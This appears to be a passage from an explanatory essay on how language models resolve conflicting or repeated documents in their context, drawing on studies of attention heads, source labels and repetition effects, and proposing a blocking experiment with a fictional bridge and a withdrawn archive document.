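Kukreja and colleagues then tested two interventions on math problems, multi-document questions and biomedical questions with added irrelevant material. Blocking about ten intrusion heads from reading the context at the final position recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also read useful context, recovered only 31%. The second intervention replaced the model's whole internal state at that position, in one layer, with the state from the same prompt without the irrelevant material.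 It recovered 98%, but it is only a diagnostic tool because it requires that clean prompt.

This mechanism could explain part of the early drop in Wang and colleagues' curves. A false segment may draw attention away from the question as well as supply a wrong answer. An experimenter could test how much of the drop comes from distraction by replacing the single false segment with an irrelevant, harmless one of the same length. If agreement with the reference answer fell almost as far, the falsehood itself would account for little of the drop.

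The result shows that a model can retain information about one part of a prompt but use it less because of another part. The irrelevant sentence isn't a competing cue in the strict sense, though, because it doesn't predict "Berlin".

### What decides which document wins

When documents disagree, repetition can matter more than the stated source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or other entity. They presented every pair in both orders and measured how adding source labels changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favored governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without.

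The researchers then added support for the social media answer, while a government table supported the competing answer. The figures below are average changes in preference, in percentage points.

| Support from social media | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

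Every model preferred the social media answer when it was repeated, whether the second copy came from the same user or a different one, even though only a different user could add new evidence. The models responded mainly to the repeated text. Averaging three tables with equal weights would raise the repeated answer from 50% to 67%, but repetition had a larger effect.

Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues reduced the repetition effect in Gemma-3-4B by up to 79% by combining fine-tuning with a prompt about credibility. Their tests required models to choose immediately between fixed answers, so models that reason in writing before answering might behave differently.

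Relevance and position also matter for real web pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting AI search tools to cite a page, identifies them as the two most robust factors. In one experiment in the survey, Vishwakarma and colleagues varied 18 factors over 252,000 trials with six models, and relevance and position had the most influence on which source a model cited first. In another, Puerto and colleagues found that moving a source higher in the context had more effect than most ways of rewriting it. However, a citation doesn't prove that the source determined the answer.

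According to the survey, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that models strongly favored text that explicitly addressed the question, often over text with scientific references or a neutral tone. This doesn't contradict Schuster and colleagues' results, because the tables they compared were equally relevant and differed in their labels.

On real topics, a model can also draw on what it learned in training. Zeng, He and colleagues, in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, report that models tend to rely too heavily on supplied documents, which makes the models easy to mislead. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue that a model should weigh its confidence in its own knowledge against its confidence in the document. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) introduces separate measures of how strongly a context influences an answer and how easily a model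 changes its answer about an entity. Both measures are related to how familiar the model is likely to be with the entity.

Knowledge from training could also act as the blocking cue, as in the earlier example with peanuts. Suppose an unfamiliar encyclopedia states ten facts that the model already learned in training. Under a delta rule, these facts produce little prediction error, so the encyclopedia gains little influence over later answers. If the model instead weighs the evidence, the encyclopedia should gain influence, because ten correct statements make a source more credible. The control would be an equally unfamiliar encyclopedia with ten facts that the model didn't learn in training.

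### When the first document is withdrawn

Documents that agree test blocking more directly. Suppose a city archive says that the fictional Velk Bridge opened in 1931, and a newspaper then gives the same year. A social media post says 1934, which keeps the model from being certain. Finally, a message says, "The archive document is no longer licensed for use. Please disregard it." The test measures how strongly the model now relies on the newspaper.

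In the control prompt, the archive document is the same length but is about a different bridge. The newspaper, the post and the withdrawal message stay the same. The experimenter should ask for the opening year only once, at the end, because an earlier answer of "1931" would become another cue.

A competition account predicts that the newspaper will have less influence than in the control. Suppose each document gains strength from the error left by the documents before it, with a learning rate of 0.8 for the archive and 0.5 for the newspaper. The archive reaches 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.2, so the newspaper gains only 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the control. Withdrawing the archive removes its 0.8 but leaves the newspaper at 0.1, so the blocking index is 0.80.

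In an evidence-weighing account, the newspaper is a separate report that keeps its value. Suppose 1931 and 1934 are equally likely at first, the newspaper multiplies the odds of 1931 over 1934 by four, and the post halves them. After the withdrawal, the odds are 4 to 2 in favor of 1931, a 67% probability, just as in the control. An expired license doesn't make a document wrong, so the archive's agreement might even make the newspaper seem more reliable.

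Two further versions help to separate the accounts. The table leaves out the post, which is the same throughout.

| Order and reason for withdrawal | Newspaper's strength under competition | Probability of 1931 under evidence weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, then newspaper; license expired | 0.10 | 67% |
| Unrelated archive document, then newspaper; license expired | 0.50 | 67% |
| Newspaper, then archive; license expired | 0.50 | 67% |
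| Archive, then newspaper that copied it; archive was wrong | 0.10 | 33% |

In the last row, the newspaper offers no independent evidence, so only the post still counts. A model that weighs evidence should therefore rely less on the newspaper when the reason for the withdrawal also discredits the newspaper. The competition account predicts the same weak reliance for either reason, because reliance depends on what the model had already learned when it reached the newspaper.

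The reversed order, which needs its own control, also helps test whether a model misreads the withdrawal as a sign that 1931 is wrong. Such a misreading should reduce the model's reliance on the newspaper in both orders, whereas this version of the competition account predicts a loss only when the archive comes first. If competition instead arises at the test, as in Miller and Matzel's theory, the order might not matter, and varying the reason for the withdrawal would be more informative.

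The model might also keep using the archive document after it is withdrawn, as it might with a withdrawn request. An experimenter can test this by replacing the newspaper article with an unrelated one and checking whether the withdrawn document still raises the probability of 1931.

Schuster and colleagues' results don't settle which account is right. A second agreeing table had a large effect, so the models clearly didn't ignore redundant documents. But the government table contradicted both, so a delta rule would still have had plenty of error to learn from. A copy from the same user had nearly the same effect, which also counts against the idea that the models weighed the evidence carefully. If models mainly respond to repetition, the newspaper should keep its full influence after the withdrawal, even when it only copied the archive's mistake.
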